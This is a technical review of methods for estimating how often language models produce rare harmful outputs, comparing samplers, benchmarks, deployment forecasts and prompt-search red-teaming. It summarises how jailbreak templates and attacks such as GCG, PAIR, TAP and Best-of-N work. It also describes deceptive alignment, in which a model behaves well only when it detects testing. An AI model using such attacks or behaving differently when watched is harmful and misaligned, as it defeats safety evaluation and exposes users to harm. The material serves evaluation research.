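Liu and colleagues' main toxic-story comparison used a prompt about a girl who tries to open an old cabinet. From 1,048,576 plain draws, they estimated that the story model gives this prompt a toxic continuation with probability 1.24 in 100,000. They limited every other method to 14,336 texts per run and report 40 runs.

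| Method | Mean estimate, per 100,000 | Standard deviation between runs | Error of the mean | Hit rate | Runs with no hits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twisted sequential Monte Carlo | 1.37 | 4.31 | 10.5% | 44.7% | 12.5% |
| Altered model (Angell and colleagues) | 1.67 | 3.72 | 34.7% | 45.0% | 10.9% |
| Weighted ensemble, harm score only | 1.86 | 4.79 | 49.7% | 97.3% | 5.9% |
| Weighted ensemble, activations first | 1.29 | 2.00 | 4.2% | 76.7% | 2.9% |

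The method with the highest hit rate would have been the best way to find toxic stories, but it also had the widest spread, which would have made it the worst estimator of their frequency.

The errors of the means are weak evidence about which method is better. The reference probability was estimated from about 13 toxic stories, which gives it a relative error of 28%. With a spread of 4.31, the mean of 40 twisted runs is uncertain by about 55% of the true value, so an error of 10.5% was good luck. Even the best weighted ensemble variant has an uncertainty of about 25%.

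The spread is a better guide, although it can also mislead. Plain sampling with 14,336 texts would have a standard deviation of 2.94. By the formula that Liu and colleagues use for their own method, twisted sequential Monte Carlo was as precise as plain sampling with 47% of that number of texts, and the altered model was as precise as plain sampling with 63%. But both methods used 10,240 texts for training and only 4,096 for the estimate. If only the 4,096 are counted, plain sampling would need 1.6 and 2.2 times as many texts to be as precise. A tester who wanted many estimates for the same prompt could train once and keep that modest advantage.

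The twist was also trained on little data. Liu and colleagues implemented twisted sequential Monte Carlo themselves, following the set-up of Zhao and colleagues. Zhao and colleagues had used about five million texts to train their twist on very toxic stories, and a budget of 10,240 is about 500 times smaller. At this probability, 10,240 plain draws would include a toxic story only about one time in eight. For the altered model, Liu and colleagues ran Angell and colleagues' published code with its default settings.

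Their own method had another advantage in the comparison on the toxic stories, because they chose its variants after trying many. They tested 32 combinations of internal signal and switching point on the prompt "Once upon a time, there was a". The three in the comparison had errors of 10% to 25%. The median error across all 32 was 54%, slightly worse than the 46.6% of twisted sequential Monte Carlo. Someone with a new prompt and no reference would not know which variant to pick.

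### The jailbreak comparison

Liu and colleagues avoided this problem in a second test by fixing one variant, based on the final layer's activations, for all prompts. They ran it on Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B with one StrongREJECT request from each of six categories. Its estimates had the lowest error in all twelve cases, between 6.5% and 34.9%. Three of the results for Llama are:

| Category | Reference probability | Twisted hit rate | Twisted estimate | Weighted ensemble estimate |
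|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disinformation | 2.59% | 1.56% | 1.18% | 2.23% |
| Hate and harassment | 3.79% | 1.17% | 0.79% | 3.19% |
| Illegal goods | 0.25% | 0% | 0% | 0.31% |

Twisted sequential Monte Carlo underestimated the probability by 54% and 79% in the first two categories and found no harmful outputs in the third. It also produced harmful outputs less often than the base model, so training had made the sampler worse. In the hate category, this difference is far too large to be due to chance.

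Each run was limited to 1,024 answers, of which the learned methods used 768 for training and 256 for the estimate. Each run of twisted sequential Monte Carlo thus produced about four harmful answers on disinformation, three on hate and none on illegal goods. Plain sampling with all 1,024 answers would be expected to produce 27, 39 and 3, respectively.

Plain sampling would also have matched the weighted ensemble on the two more common behaviours. Its standard deviation would have been 19% of the true probability for disinformation and 16% for hate, compared with 20% for the weighted ensemble on both. On illegal goods, the weighted ensemble's standard deviation was clearly lower, at 27% compared with 62% for plain sampling, though the 27% is uncertain because it comes from only five runs. Liu and colleagues used plain sampling only as the reference, so their table of results does not include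 it at the same budget as the other methods.

These behaviours were common, perhaps partly because Liu and colleagues set the harm threshold at 0.5 or 0.7 for these requests, while Angell and colleagues required 0.75 on the same scale. The choice of Llama model may be another reason. Liu and colleagues call it safety-aligned, but the name they list belongs to the version without instruction training. The test shows that a twist trained on 768 answers is useless, and that weighted ensemble sampling is a safe choice for a small budget. It gives little evidence of how either method would do on Llama when the probability of harm is 1 in 100,000.

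Weighted ensemble sampling was also faster because it requires no training. On one consumer graphics card, it took 90 minutes to run the Llama experiment, compared with 109 for twisted sequential Monte Carlo and 176 for the altered model.

### When the definition of harm changes

Developers sometimes revise their definition of harm after finishing a test. With weighted ensemble sampling, they can run the new scorer on the stored texts and add up the weights of those it flags. The sum is an unbiased estimate of how often the model produces harmful output under the new definition, because the old definition affected only which texts the method copied.

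A proposal that concentrates on the old definition may hardly ever write the newly included texts. Liu and colleagues prove a lower limit on the resulting error. If ρ is the share of the new target that the old definition left out, and η is the probability that the old proposal writes such text, then the squared relative error with N draws is at least:

(ρ²/η − 1) / N

Suppose half of the harm under the new definition was not covered by the old one, and the old proposal produces that half once in 10,000 draws. The limit is then about 2,500/N, so an error of 10% takes at least 250,000 draws. A perfect sampler for the old definition never produces that half (η = 0), so no number of draws is enough.

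They tested this by lowering the toxicity threshold for a prompt about a rhinoceros in a forest, which raised the probability of a toxic story from 4.4 to 28.9 in 100,000. The error of twisted sequential Monte Carlo rose from 7.5% to 60.9%, and that of the altered model rose from 3.2% to 58.1%. The error of weighted ensemble sampling with activations from the final layer fell from 3.7% to 1.2%. The reference value at the lower threshold is based on about 300 toxic stories, so chance error in that value does not explain the larger errors.

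Lowering a threshold adds milder forms of the same behaviour. Adding a new category, such as leaking private data, would be a harder test. The stored texts would still give an unbiased estimate, but the method might have discarded most of the openings that lead to leaks, so the estimate would depend mainly on a few texts with large weights. A tester who uses a learned sampler can reduce this problem by training it for a broad definition of harm from the start. The tester can safely narrow the definition later, because the sampler already covers every output that still counts as harmful.

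### Splitting and regrowing finished texts

Multilevel splitting can work on complete samples as well as on text that is still being generated. With complete samples, it replaces those that score below a threshold with copies of the rest, makes small random changes to the copies without letting any fall below the threshold, and then raises the threshold.

The random changes must preserve the original distribution above the threshold, which is easier to do with numbers than with words. Parulekar and Liu estimate over prompts, so they apply the changes to activations instead. They have to approximate the distribution of activations with a fitted one, and any error in the fit carries over into the estimate.

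Wu and Hilton's method, an alternative to splitting, cuts each activation into two parts and recombines parts from different samples. This gives n² combinations from n samples, but it assumes that the parts are independent and tends to overestimate the probability of rare events. When errors in both directions counted about equally, splitting was more accurate on models with one and four layers, and the two methods were nearly tied on a two-layer model. When underestimates counted much more, the recombination method could score better because of its tendency to overestimate. A tester looking for catastrophic behaviour might reasonably prefer overestimates, even though it means investigating more false alarms.

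Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, borrow a different method from physics, called transition path sampling. It cuts a finished text at a random point and lets the base model write a new ending. With an exponentiated score as the potential and texts of fixed length, the base model's probabilities cancel, and the sampler accepts the new version with probability:

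min(1, exp(β · (h_new − h_old)))

The sampler always accepts a change that raises the score and sometimes accepts one that lowers it. Over many steps, its texts come to follow the target distribution for that β. Runs at neighbouring values of β produce overlapping sets of texts, so a tester can use the overlap to estimate the ratio of their normalising constants, Z. By linking these ratios back to β = 0, where the target is the base model and Z = 1, the tester can recover the probability of any score.

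Dorman and colleagues tested this on an 8-million-parameter story model, using a formula for reading difficulty in place of a harm score. With the same number of tokens, about 400 million, their method could estimate probabilities several orders of magnitude smaller than plain sampling could. Doubling the number of steps could still change the most extreme estimates substantially, so they regard these as correct only to about an order of magnitude. Many of the "difficult" texts repeated one syllable dozens of times, which the formula counts as a very long word. If a harm scorer had a similar weakness, the sampler would also favor outputs that score high without being harmful.

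The basic version works without token probabilities, as long as the model will continue a given opening. But it depends on a graded score, and Dorman and colleagues say that a rare property needs a smoothly varying substitute.

### From tested prompts to deployment

Most of these methods estimate the probability of harm for one prompt, whereas a deployed model receives a great many. If a share F(τ) of prompts has a harm probability of at most τ, the chance that at least one of n new prompts exceeds τ is:

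1 − F(τ)ⁿ

For example, if one prompt in 1,000 exceeds τ, a batch of 1,000 new prompts contains such a prompt 63% of the time. A tester can estimate F directly from the tested prompts only up to the riskiest one. To estimate F beyond that point, the tester has to assume something about the shape of the tail.

Jones and colleagues make that assumption explicit. They estimate the probability of a behaviour for each of many prompts, measure how quickly prompts become rarer as that probability rises, and extrapolate to the number of prompts expected in deployment. Extreme value theory supports this extrapolation, because under broad conditions the largest of many independent values, suitably rescaled, tends to follow one of three known families of distributions.

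Suppose that one of 1,000 tested prompts has a harm probability above 1 in 100,000, and that prompts become ten times rarer each time that probability triples. Then one prompt in a million would have a harm probability above about 1 in 3,700. The forecast fails if the pattern breaks beyond the tested range, or if users send different kinds of prompts from those in the test, for example because they are deliberately looking for harmful answers.

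Estimating each prompt's risk by repeated sampling took too much computation for Jones and colleagues, so they used the probability of a particular handwritten answer, which takes a single pass through the model. That probability can be a poor substitute, because a model may have many ways to give dangerous help and the handwritten answer covers only one. Angell and colleagues suggest replacing that probability with their own estimates.

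They also tested a simpler forecast that estimates F directly from the data. They split 7,725 reworded requests at random, used 30% to estimate F, and predicted the highest risks among the other 70% quite accurately. But the rewordings came from only 309 original requests, so nearly every original request had rewordings in both parts. The second part was also only 2.3 times as large as the first, while a forecast from a few thousand prompts to billions involves far more extrapolation.

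Noise in the estimates for individual prompts adds another error. The highest estimate is often too high by chance, so it tends to exaggerate the worst risk. A tester can correct this with little extra computation by drawing fresh samples for the highest-ranked prompts, as Angell and colleagues did for the riskiest rewordings. Importance sampling more often underestimates risk, which can hide risky prompts. This is harder to correct because the tester can't tell the overlooked prompts from safe ones.

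## Comparison with prompting, steering and fine-tuning

A tester can get harmful text by using a system prompt, an instruction that the model reads before the user's message, to tell the model to swear or give bad advice. Many models will comply. This takes almost no effort, but the answers can differ from the harmful ones that the model would write without such an instruction.

Xun and colleagues give an example from Qwen3.5-0.8B, the small model in their benchmark. When a user asks for major social networking tools, the model mentions ChatGPT in about 5 of every 100,000 answers. In the genuine answer they print, it lists ChatGPT under a heading about AI tools. With a system prompt chosen from a pool of 1,024, it instead introduces itself as ChatGPT before answering. A developer who saw only the prompted answer would investigate why the model misidentifies itself, but the genuine answer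 suggests that the model applies the term "social networking" too broadly.

Instructing a model to produce a behaviour can also change the rest of its answer. Developers train models to carry out instructions, so a model told to swear tends to do so early and in a matching tone, whereas a rare answer that contains swearing without the instruction may be a dry explanation with one swear word in it. If the model treated "use a swear word" purely as information about what its answer will contain, its answers would follow the target distribution. The wording of the instruction also affects the answers. For profanity, Xun and colleagues told the model to put the word in its first sentence because they cut answers off at 50 tokens.

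The mismatch can be large even if no single word looks odd. On the "get sandbagged" question, the selected prompt has a reverse KL of 25.2. If its profane answers ran to the full 50 tokens, the prompt made each token only about twice as likely on average. Over 50 tokens, that multiplies to a factor of about 4 × 10¹⁴, of which the higher hit rate accounts for a factor of only about 5,000.

### A common test for all the methods

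PosteriorBench, the benchmark that Xun and colleagues built from their billion stored answers, compares ways of building a sampler for a fixed prompt. Its 20 prompts are short English opening messages from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations. Its seven behaviours are simple stand-ins for unwanted ones: an em dash, a Chinese character, a mention of ChatGPT, a certain swear word, a mention of goblins, phrasing of the form "it's not X, it's Y", and the same word three times in a row.

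This gives 140 pairs of prompt and behaviour. In 108 of them, at least 500 of the 50 million answers to the prompt showed the behaviour. For each behaviour, Xun and colleagues took the rarest, the middle and the most common of these 108 pairs. In the resulting 21 tasks, the probability of the behaviour ranges from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10, and in eight of them it is below 1 in 10,000.

A method takes the base model and a rule that labels answers yes or no, and must return a sampler that can both generate answers and compute the probability of any given answer. The compute used to build the sampler is measured in inferences, where generating an answer, computing its probability and taking a training step on it each count as one. This measure is accurate to within a factor of two, but it leaves out calls to other models, such as the one that writes candidate prompts.

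The finished sampler must produce the behaviour in at least 10% of 1,024 test draws. Without this requirement, the base model would get the best score, a KL of zero. The sampler may use at most two inferences per answer, which rules out rejection sampling for rare behaviours. A sampler that falls short of 10% is given a forward KL of 50, the cap, which is also the score of a program that always prints the same harmful answer.

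### Choosing among prompts

For prompt selection, a second language model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, wrote system prompts for each task, and the base model generated 16 answers with each. Of the scores tested for picking the best prompt, the hit rate was the worst, although it is the obvious choice.

One task was to generate reviews of *The Old Man and the Sea* containing an em dash, which the base model includes in 2.5% of its reviews. The prompt with the highest hit rate was an instruction to put dashes around section headings. It produced an em dash 99% of the time, with a forward KL of 23.0 and a reverse KL of 32.9. A better prompt was an instruction to use dashes for emphasis within ordinary prose. Its hit rate was only 17%, but its forward and reverse KL were lower, at 11.2 and 16.0.

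The score that found the better prompt estimates reverse KL without any samples from the target. For each prompt, it uses the hits among the 16 answers:

score = log(hit rate) + average over the hits of log[p0(x) / q(x)]

With a yes-or-no potential, the average on the right equals log Z − log(hit rate) − KL(q_hits‖σ), where q_hits is again the distribution of the sampler's hits. Adding log(hit rate) cancels the middle term and leaves log Z − KL(q_hits‖σ). Since log Z is the same for every prompt, the prompt with the highest score has the lowest reverse KL. Xun and colleagues used a version of this score that pulls the average for prompts with few hits towards the overall average, so that one or two lucky answers can't give a prompt the highest score.

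Even the best prompt usually produces only one style of answer, so they also tried mixtures of up to 16 good prompts. For each answer, the sampler picks one prompt at random, favoring those whose hits are more typical of the base model. This lowered forward KL and left reverse KL about the same. With 16 equal weights, the mixture gives any text at least a sixteenth of the probability that the best prompt for that text would give it. Compared with any single prompt, the mixture therefore lowers a text's log-probability by at most log 16, or about 2.8, and can raise it by far more on texts that the single prompt misses. Using more than 16 prompts brought little further improvement.

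### Steering and blending

Activation steering changes the model's internal state instead of its instructions. Xun and colleagues averaged the activations over answers that showed the behaviour, subtracted the average over answers that avoided it, and added the difference to the model's activations at every token. For each task they chose among two such vectors, six layers and eight strengths.

Across all 108 pairs, steering reached the 10% hit rate either on every pair for a given behaviour or on none. It succeeded for em dashes, swearing, repeated words and Chinese characters, and failed for ChatGPT, goblins and "it's not X, it's Y". Both groups included rare and fairly common pairs, so rarity doesn't explain the difference.

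Xun and colleagues also adopted Angell and colleagues' remedy of blending a sampler with the base model for the opening tokens and having the base model generate the rest. They applied it to prompted and fine-tuned models as well as steered ones, and it lowered both divergences for every method they tried. Among the samplers that had passed the hit-rate test, those that had matched worst generally improved most.

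If the base model supplies a quarter of the blend for the first four tokens and generates everything afterwards, no text can be more than 4⁴ = 256 times as likely under the base model as under the blended sampler. By the sample-size rule from the earlier section, the blended sampler then needs at most 256 times as many draws as plain sampling, whereas an unblended sampler has no such limit. However, each blended draw requires two inferences, and a strong blend may lower the hit rate back below 10%.

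### Fine-tuning on real examples

For the fine-tuning baseline, Xun and colleagues drew answers from the base model, kept the hits, and fine-tuned the model to make them more likely. They used three quarters of each budget for drawing answers and a quarter for training, and updated only the last four of the model's 24 layers.

At small budgets, prompting and steering did better than fine-tuning, because fine-tuning had too few hits to learn from. But they improved little beyond about 100,000 inferences, while fine-tuning kept improving and caught up after about a million. On every task, the fine-tuned model also matched the target better than a program that reprinted its training texts, so it had learned more than those examples.

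Researchers had developed several training methods to avoid waiting for the base model to produce hits. These methods draw from the sampler while it is still learning, so that each hit should make the next one more likely. GFlowNet fine-tuning trains the model to write each hit with probability proportional to its base-model probability. GDC trains on weighted samples from an earlier copy of the model being trained. KL-DPG minimises forward KL, as DPG did in the toxic-story experiments. None of these methods was more efficient than fine-tuning on true samples. The table gives averages over the 21 tasks at about 500,000 inferences, with three runs per task.

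| Method | Forward KL, capped | Reverse KL | Failed runs, of 63 | Median hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on true samples | 10.0 | 17.2 | 0 | 24% |
| GFlowNet | 13.5 | 20.5 | 10 | 91% |
| Contrastive twist learning | 18.6 | 19.2 | 6 | 44% |
| GDC | 22.7 | 26.8 | 2 | 29% |
| KL-DPG | 36.4 | 68.1 | 19 | 21% |

A variant, JS-DPG, had a median hit rate of 2.1%, so more than half of its runs failed. The only result in favour of an earlier method came at the largest budget, where GFlowNet's reverse KL was lower than fine-tuning's by less than one standard error.

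Failed runs explain part of the ranking. Each counts as 50 on forward KL, and without its ten failures GFlowNet's average would drop to about 6.6. Most of those failures were on the rarest tasks, which are included in fine-tuning's average of 10.0, so comparing the two averages would be unfair. For contrastive twist learning, removing the six failures still leaves an average of about 15.3, so its successful runs also missed much of the target.

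The 10% requirement hurt fine-tuning most. On the rarest task, a budget of 500,000 inferences yields about four hits, and a model trained on four examples must nearly memorise them to reach 10%. When Xun and colleagues lowered the requirement to 1%, they could use earlier, less overfitted versions of the model, and fine-tuning's divergences fell to 4.6 forward and 7.4 reverse. The divergences for contrastive twist learning hardly changed, at 18.7 forward and 20.0 reverse.

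### One task in numbers of draws

The base model uses the swear word in 5.6 out of 100,000 answers to "what does 'get sandbagged' mean?". The last column of the next table gives the sample size for each sampler on this task, calculated as e^(forward KL) divided by the hit rate. The training methods used their largest budgets. Some of the figures are too low because the forward KL was capped.

| Sampler | Forward KL | Reverse KL | Hit rate | Draws needed |
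|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sampling | 0 | 0 | 0.0056% | 18,000 |
| Fine-tuning on true samples | 3.1 | 4.3 | 18% | 120 |
| GFlowNet | 9.1 | 2.8 | 88% | 10,000 |
| Mixture of prompts | 14.2 | 22.5 | 26% | 5.6 million |
| One fixed instruction | 16.3 | 23.1 | 17% | 71 million |
| Contrastive twist learning | 20.3 | 12.1 | 80% | 820 million |
| Selected prompt | 25.1 | 25.2 | 28% | 280 billion |
| Steering | 50.0 | 47.3 | 20% | more than 10²² |

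The selected prompt produces a profane answer about a quarter of the time, but to estimate how often the unprompted model swears, a tester would need about 16 million times as many samples with the prompt as without it. The selected prompt was even worse for this estimate than the single handwritten instruction, which involved no selection.

Fine-tuning reduces the number of draws per effective sample from 18,000 to 120, but building the fine-tuned sampler took 3.7 million inferences. Most of these were draws from the base model, which would have given the tester about 180 exact samples of profane answers, and an estimate of their probability with an error of about 7%, before any training. The training itself took roughly another half a million inferences. Fine-tuning saves nearly 18,000 draws per effective sample, so it recovers the inferences used in training after about 30 further samples,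 but many testers would be satisfied with the first 180.

These draw counts are a rule of thumb, and Xun and colleagues measured less extreme errors with 960 draws per sampler. With selected prompts and mixtures, the average error levelled off at a factor of 20 to 90. Fine-tuning at its largest budget was off by a factor of about four, or a little over three with blending.

### A defence of twisted sequential Monte Carlo

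Contrastive twist learning did poorly in this benchmark, but three of the benchmark's design choices are reasons not to conclude that twisted sequential Monte Carlo does poorly in general.

Xun and colleagues gave the methods only yes-or-no labels because they consider most behaviours of interest to be yes-or-no, whereas Zhao and colleagues trained their samplers on a classifier probability in their main comparison. Xun and colleagues also note that training on exact samples did as well as twist learning or better in Zhao and colleagues' own tests. For toxicity, however, a classifier already exists, and it would be odd to discard its scores. Xun and colleagues' benchmark therefore provides little evidence about how the methods compare when a good graded scorer is available.

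Graded scores matter even more for methods that work through levels of severity. *RareTrap*, the method in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026), uses sequential Monte Carlo this way, adding thresholds until the next one would reach the target behaviour. A yes-or-no label provides no intermediate thresholds, so the benchmark leaves out adaptive multilevel twisted sequential Monte Carlo, the version designed for very rare behaviours.

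They also used the learned twist only to choose tokens, without the resampling step, because every sampler in the benchmark has to compute the probability of a given answer. With resampling, the probability of producing a particular text depends on all the other particles and every copying decision, and summing over those possibilities is infeasible. Resampling would also make it hard to stay within the limit of two inferences per answer, since a run with 50 particles that returns one text uses about 50 inferences.

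Xun and colleagues could still have run a separate test, because they had exact samples for every task. They could have included those samples in particle runs and computed upper and lower bounds on the divergence, as Zhao and colleagues did.

Resampling would probably not have helped the method much when the same twist also chooses the tokens. In the toxic-story experiment, it made no visible difference once the twist was in the proposal, and resampling can't copy an opening that no particle has written. Yang and colleagues tried a version without a learned twist, scoring partial texts with a hand-designed substitute for the event, looking two steps ahead and averaging over 20 trial particles. On ten rare events with probabilities between 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁹, it was on average 0.87 times as efficient as plain sampling. Liu and colleagues did get a modest gain by resampling text from the unaltered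 base model, but they had a graded score and the model's activations to guide them. Nobody has run full twisted sequential Monte Carlo on the PosteriorBench tasks.

### Larger models

Training a model with around 30 billion parameters was too expensive for this study, so the tests on larger models cover only prompts, steering and blending. Xun and colleagues ran two tasks on each of Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma-4-31B-it, all with the same question about how to excel in life without being genetically gifted. The behaviours were em dashes, Chinese characters and the phrasing "it's not X, it's Y", with probabilities from 0.0094% to 2.8%.

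Every method still had a high KL. The same score picked the best prompts, and blending helped again. Steering beat the fixed instruction on Gemma, but both behaviours tested there were among those on which it had never failed with the small model. For Chinese characters, these are the reverse KLs on the question that all three models share:

| Model | Steering | Fixed instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 11.9 | 23.9 |
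| Qwen3.8-27B | 14.8 | 28.0 |
| Gemma-4-31B-it | 37.5 | 88.2 |

The mismatch grew from the smallest model to the largest. This may be because a stronger model's answers are more predictable, which makes departures from its usual style far less likely, but three models and one question are too few to tell. The results do suggest that better instruction-following alone won't make prompting faithful.

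### Why longer answers have a larger KL

The other extension used full answers of up to 2,048 tokens from the small model, and two behaviours that only a language-model judge can recognise. Sincerely encouraging the user to commit suicide had a probability of 2.2 in 10,000, and claiming to have a physical body had a probability of 8.6 in 10,000. The definitions came from *WeirdChat* (Chowdhury, Laidlaw and colleagues, 2026), a catalogue of more than 1,300 patterns of odd or harmful behaviour in open models.

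Every method did worse on these behaviours than on the main benchmark, although neither is especially rare. Length is one reason. The divergence of a whole text is the sum of the divergences at each token:

KL(q‖σ) = Σ E_q[KL(q(next token | text so far) ‖ σ(next token | text so far))], summed over all positions

If a sampler's next-token probabilities differ from the target's by an average KL of 0.1 per token, the total KL is 5 over 50 tokens and about 205 over 2,048 tokens. At the longer length the importance weights are useless, even though the sampler chooses each token just as well. For a person who reads the answers to learn what kinds of harm occur, the total KL exaggerates how much worse the longer samples are, since much of it may come from harmless sentences before and after the harmful one. KL is still a fair way to compare samplers on the same task.

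The behaviours were also harder to produce. A direct instruction to encourage suicide failed the 10% test in every run, so instructing a model to produce a harmful behaviour may not work. Fine-tuning passed the test for both behaviours, but only after hundreds of passes over the same examples, when the model had already overfitted them. With a 1% requirement, fine-tuning had the lowest forward and reverse KL for claiming to have a body. For encouraging suicide, it had the lowest reverse KL and tied with the instruction on forward KL.

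Chowdhury and colleagues report that when a model judges the answers, automated searches over prompts often exploit gaps in the judge's rules. An early version of their self-harm judge counted advice to put ice on the skin as harmful, and they had to revise the rules over several rounds, with people checking what the search had found. Xun and colleagues guarded against this problem by having a second, stronger model review every answer that the first judge flagged. A sampler chosen for its hit rate is especially vulnerable, because a prompt whose answers are reliably misjudged as harmful also has a high hit rate.

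### When a cheap sampler is good enough

The proportions don't matter for some purposes, such as testing whether a filter catches profanity. That test needs many profane texts of different kinds, and a handful of system prompts will supply them within minutes. But prompted text tends to be blatant, and a filter that catches an answer full of swearing may miss a dry definition with one swear word in it. It therefore makes sense to add any genuine examples that plain sampling has turned up.

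A prompted answer can also prove that a harmful output is possible. The tester computes the probability that the unprompted model writes that exact text, which is a lower bound on the model's probability of harm. This bound is usually far too low to be useful. If the model gives each token of a 50-token text a probability of 0.3, the bound is about 7 × 10⁻²⁷.

An error of a factor of 20 to 90 may be tolerable in a rough estimate. Such an estimate can still distinguish a behaviour that occurs once in a thousand answers from one that occurs once in a billion, which helps decide which prompts deserve a closer look. But the errors are mostly underestimates, so a low estimate from a prompted sampler is weak evidence that a prompt is safe.

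*Predicting Rare LLM Failures with 30 Fewer Rollouts* describes a method that doesn't try to match the text at all. It measures how often an interpolated version of the model fails, at settings where failure is common, and extrapolates back to the original. Suppose the failure rate is 10% at one setting and falls tenfold with each equal step towards the original model. If the original is five steps away, its estimated failure rate is 1 in a million, even though nobody has seen it fail. The method works with any pass-or-fail check, including a multi-turn red-teaming pipeline. It assumes that the logarithm of the failure rate follows a straight line across the settings, an empirical pattern that may not hold elsewhere.

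There are also fewer alternatives to low-compute samplers when a behaviour is very rare. PosteriorBench stops at 1 in 100,000 because each task needed about 500 genuine hits. At 1 in a billion, fine-tuning on true samples is infeasible. A tester then has to choose among prompts, steering and learned twists without exact samples to check them against, and the benchmark's ranking may not hold for behaviours that rare.

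## Comparison with searching for harmful prompts

All the samplers described so far keep the user's prompt fixed and look for harmful answers to it. Most red-teaming instead varies the prompt to find one that leads to a harmful answer.

A single distribution connects the two. Let d(u) be the probability that a user sends prompt u, and Z(u) the probability of a harmful answer to it. With a yes-or-no potential, the joint target over prompts and answers is:

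σ(u, x) = d(u) · p0(x | u) · φ(x) / Σ d(u) · Z(u)

A language model that simulates users, as Xun and colleagues suggest, could supply d. Each prompt's share of this target is proportional to d(u) · Z(u), whereas an attacker looks only for a high Z(u). If users send an ordinary prompt a million times a day and 1 in 100,000 answers is harmful, that prompt causes an average of ten harmful answers a day. A jailbreak that works nine times in ten, but is sent only once by one person, causes an average of 0.9 harmful answers. An attacker would find the jailbreak and pass over the ordinary prompt.

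### The argument for sampling outputs

Zhao and colleagues describe sampling undesirable outputs as a useful part of automated red-teaming. The argument for this needs four premises: the model has some chance of producing a harmful output on the tested prompt, the scorer detects that output as harmful, the most probable harmful outputs are the ones users will encounter, and the sampler uses less compute than plain sampling, even with training included.

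In theory, a model that samples without truncation gives every text some probability. But a harmful output may be so unlikely on the tested prompt that no sampler finds it, while a different wording would readily produce it. To measure how much the wording matters, Kapoor and colleagues repeated their branch-following measurement, which they call harmful reachability, with the same 100 requests placed in 18 known jailbreak templates.

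| Model | Reachability, request as written | Reachability, worst template | Requests with a harmful answer under any template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.004 | 0.906 | 100% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.004 | 0.907 | 100% |
| Mistral-7B | 0.211 | 0.782 | 100% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.002 | 0.144 | 76.7% |

Qwen2.5-7B is more dangerous than Mistral under the worst template, but a tester who sampled only answers to the unaltered requests would consider it far safer. The first premise can therefore be true but of little use to someone worried about jailbreaks.

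In their search experiments, Kapoor and colleagues computed these scores from small trees, with at most two branches at each of eight tokens and so at most 256 endings. The judge saw only the opening of each answer, so the score probably measures mainly whether the model starts to comply. It still predicts how often longer samples are harmful. Across 540 pairs of request and template per model, its rank correlation with the share of harmful answers in 100 draws was between 0.53 and 0.73. The template with the highest score succeeded 2.6 to 7.4 times as often as a random template.

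### Scorer errors

Samplers and attackers both miss any harm that the scorer never flags. Errors that differ between models also distort comparisons, as Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, show with a simple formula. If a is the true share of harmful answers, then:

expected share flagged = detection rate · a + false-alarm rate · (1 − a)

In one example, half of the answers from each of two models are harmful, and the judge is right 80% of the time on both. On the first model, it catches 76% of harmful answers and wrongly flags 16% of harmless ones, so the measured rate of harmful answers is 46%. On the second, it catches 90% and wrongly flags 30%, so the measured rate is 60%. The second model therefore looks more dangerous, although both give harmful answers equally often.

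Prompt search may make such errors more common, because garbled prompts can produce nonsensical answers that judges misclassify as harmful. Sampling answers to an ordinary prompt avoids this problem. But when harm is very rare, false alarms can still outnumber real cases. The second premise is therefore weakest for the rarest harms, where a sampler is most useful.

### Whether users will meet these outputs

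For a given prompt, the target contains harmful answers in the same proportions that users would see. But testers choose the prompts, and users may send different ones. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton point out that an input too rare to matter in training can become common after release, especially if someone chooses it deliberately. Their hardest case is deceptive alignment, in which a model looks for signs that it is being tested and behaves well only when it finds them. Such a model might give no harmful answers in a million samples from a prompt that looks like a test. Wu and Hilton suggest testing on a distribution of inputs wide enough that anything the model could encounter in use has some probability.

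Using realistic prompts answers part of the objection. According to *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, OpenAI already estimates how often unwanted behaviour occurs in simulated deployment conversations, but the estimates become imprecise when the behaviour is very rare. Output samplers could make these estimates more precise, though they would not help against a user who invents a new jailbreak.

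### The cost of one sampler per prompt

Red-teamers usually want a few harmful answers to each of many prompts, which is the worst case for a sampler that needs separate training on each prompt. The toxic-story experiment trained its twist on five million texts. Doing the same for each of 100 prompts would take 500 million texts, while drawing 10,000 plain samples per prompt would take one million.

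Xun and colleagues ask whether a sampler could learn from examples written by other means, which are easier to produce than genuine ones, and still match the target. They leave the question open.

The fourth premise is more plausible for samplers that don't need to be trained for each prompt, such as Angell and colleagues' altered model and weighted ensemble sampling. Both beat plain sampling in at least some tests.

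### How prompt-search attacks work

One early approach was to have a language model write the attacks. In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022) had a 280-billion-parameter model write half a million conversation-opening questions. They then put these questions to a chatbot based on the same model, and a classifier flagged 18,444 of the replies (3.7%) as offensive. The researchers wanted fluent questions because these resemble what users might ask, unlike the strings of odd characters that some other attacks produce.

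They then used reinforcement learning to make the questions more provocative. This raised the share of offensive replies to over 40%, but 78% of the questions now contained the word "invisible". They had included a penalty for departing from the starting model to prevent this kind of collapse. In theory, the best solution to such a training problem has the same form as the exponentiated-score target, with questions in place of answers:

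new probability of u ∝ starting probability of u · exp(β · reward), with β = (1 − α)/α

Here α is the weight on the penalty. Lowering α from 0.4 to 0.3 raises β from 1.5 to 2.3. The questions from the run at 0.4 were about as varied and as effective as those of paid human adversaries. The repetitive questions came from the run at 0.3.

Gradient-guided suffix search changes individual tokens. The best-known version is greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), which Andy Zou and colleagues introduced in 2023. It adds a string of tokens to the end of a harmful request and repeatedly replaces some of them, using the model's gradients to find replacements that are likely to raise the probability of a fixed, compliant opening to the answer. Computing these gradients requires the model's weights, but an attacker can search on an open model and try the resulting suffix on a closed one.

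Other attacks need only the text of the answers. In PAIR, an attacker model reads each reply and revises its prompt. TAP does the same along several branches and drops the weaker ones. Best-of-N tries many randomly altered versions of a request and succeeds if any of them works.

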